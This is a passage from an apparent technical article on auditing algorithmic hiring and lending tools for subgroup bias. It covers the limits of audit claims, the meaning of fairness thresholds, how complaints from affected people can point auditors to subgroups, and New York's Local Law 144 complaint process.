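|---|---|---|
| Rates for a fixed list of groups, with margins of error | "The model met the threshold for these groups" | Disparities in any group not on the list |
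| A heuristic search, such as linear regression | "This method found no group above the threshold" | Disparities the method cannot detect, even within the class it searched |
| A complete count, or a learner with a guarantee whose data passed the required tests | "No group in this class has unfairness above this limit" | Smaller disparities, and groups outside the class |
| A named group, checked on fresh records | "The model treats this group differently" | A good reason for the difference, or a worse-treated group |

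Hsu and colleagues envisage a guarantee for data that pass the tests, but it would cover only subgroups defined by halfspaces and only disparities above the learner's error. If the data fail the tests, the auditor can report what the search found but cannot give the guarantee.

An audit report should state the limit as a number, because "fair up to ε" can allow large disparities. If a model accepts half the population, a limit of 0.1 allows it to accept 70 percent of one half and 30 percent of the other, and a limit of 0.05 allows 60 and 40 percent. Guaranteeing the four-fifths rule even for groups that large requires a limit of at most 0.028. With 20 Gaussian attributes, the random search described earlier can feasibly reach an error of 0.05 but not 0.02. An auditor working with that many attributes can therefore rule out extreme disparities over halfspaces, but not every disparity that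 regulators consider suspicious.

Published audits often claim more than this. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants had no recorded demographic data. Neither claim would follow from the ratios alone, even if the records were complete.

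### Complaints from affected people

A complaint can identify the subgroup to check, which is the part of an audit that is hard to compute. If someone suspects that a tool rejects women returning from parental leave, an auditor with suitable records can check that group without a search. Because the group is fixed, the auditor can also compare acceptance rates directly instead of weighting the gap by the group's size. About 225 members are enough to distinguish an acceptance rate of 40 percent from an overall rate of 50 percent by three standard errors.

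The complaint does not have to describe the group exactly if the model follows a simple trend. Suppose the attributes are Gaussian and a lender accepts exactly the people on one side of a boundary through the average person. A complaint that gets the boundary's direction wrong by 30 degrees still identifies a group with an unfairness of 0.167, two thirds of the true maximum. For the banded lender, an error of 10 degrees hides almost all of the disparity. Complaints are therefore most useful for finding broad patterns that people can notice, and are of very little help with the patterns used in the cryptographic proofs.

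An agency must guard against groups defined by the outcome, such as "everyone the tool wrongly rejected". A valid check defines the group by its members' attributes and uses the records of people other than those who complained. Testing many complaints also raises the chance of a false alarm, but the margin of error needed to account for this grows slowly. With 10,000 records, the margin for one group's unfairness is about 0.005 at 95 percent confidence, and covering 1,000 groups at once widens it to about 0.010.

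New York's complaint system has produced little of this information. The vendor's blog post reports that the city received two complaints in two years, and that operators correctly routed only 3 of the state auditors' 12 test calls. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law, also describes unclear instructions for complainants and inconsistent handling of their reports.

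Applicants also lack the records to test a suspicion themselves. They see their own result and a published summary of up to 23 groups, from which nobody can calculate the selection rate for women returning from parental leave. The employer, the vendor or an agency with access to individual records would have to calculate it, and would first need to know whether each applicant had taken leave.
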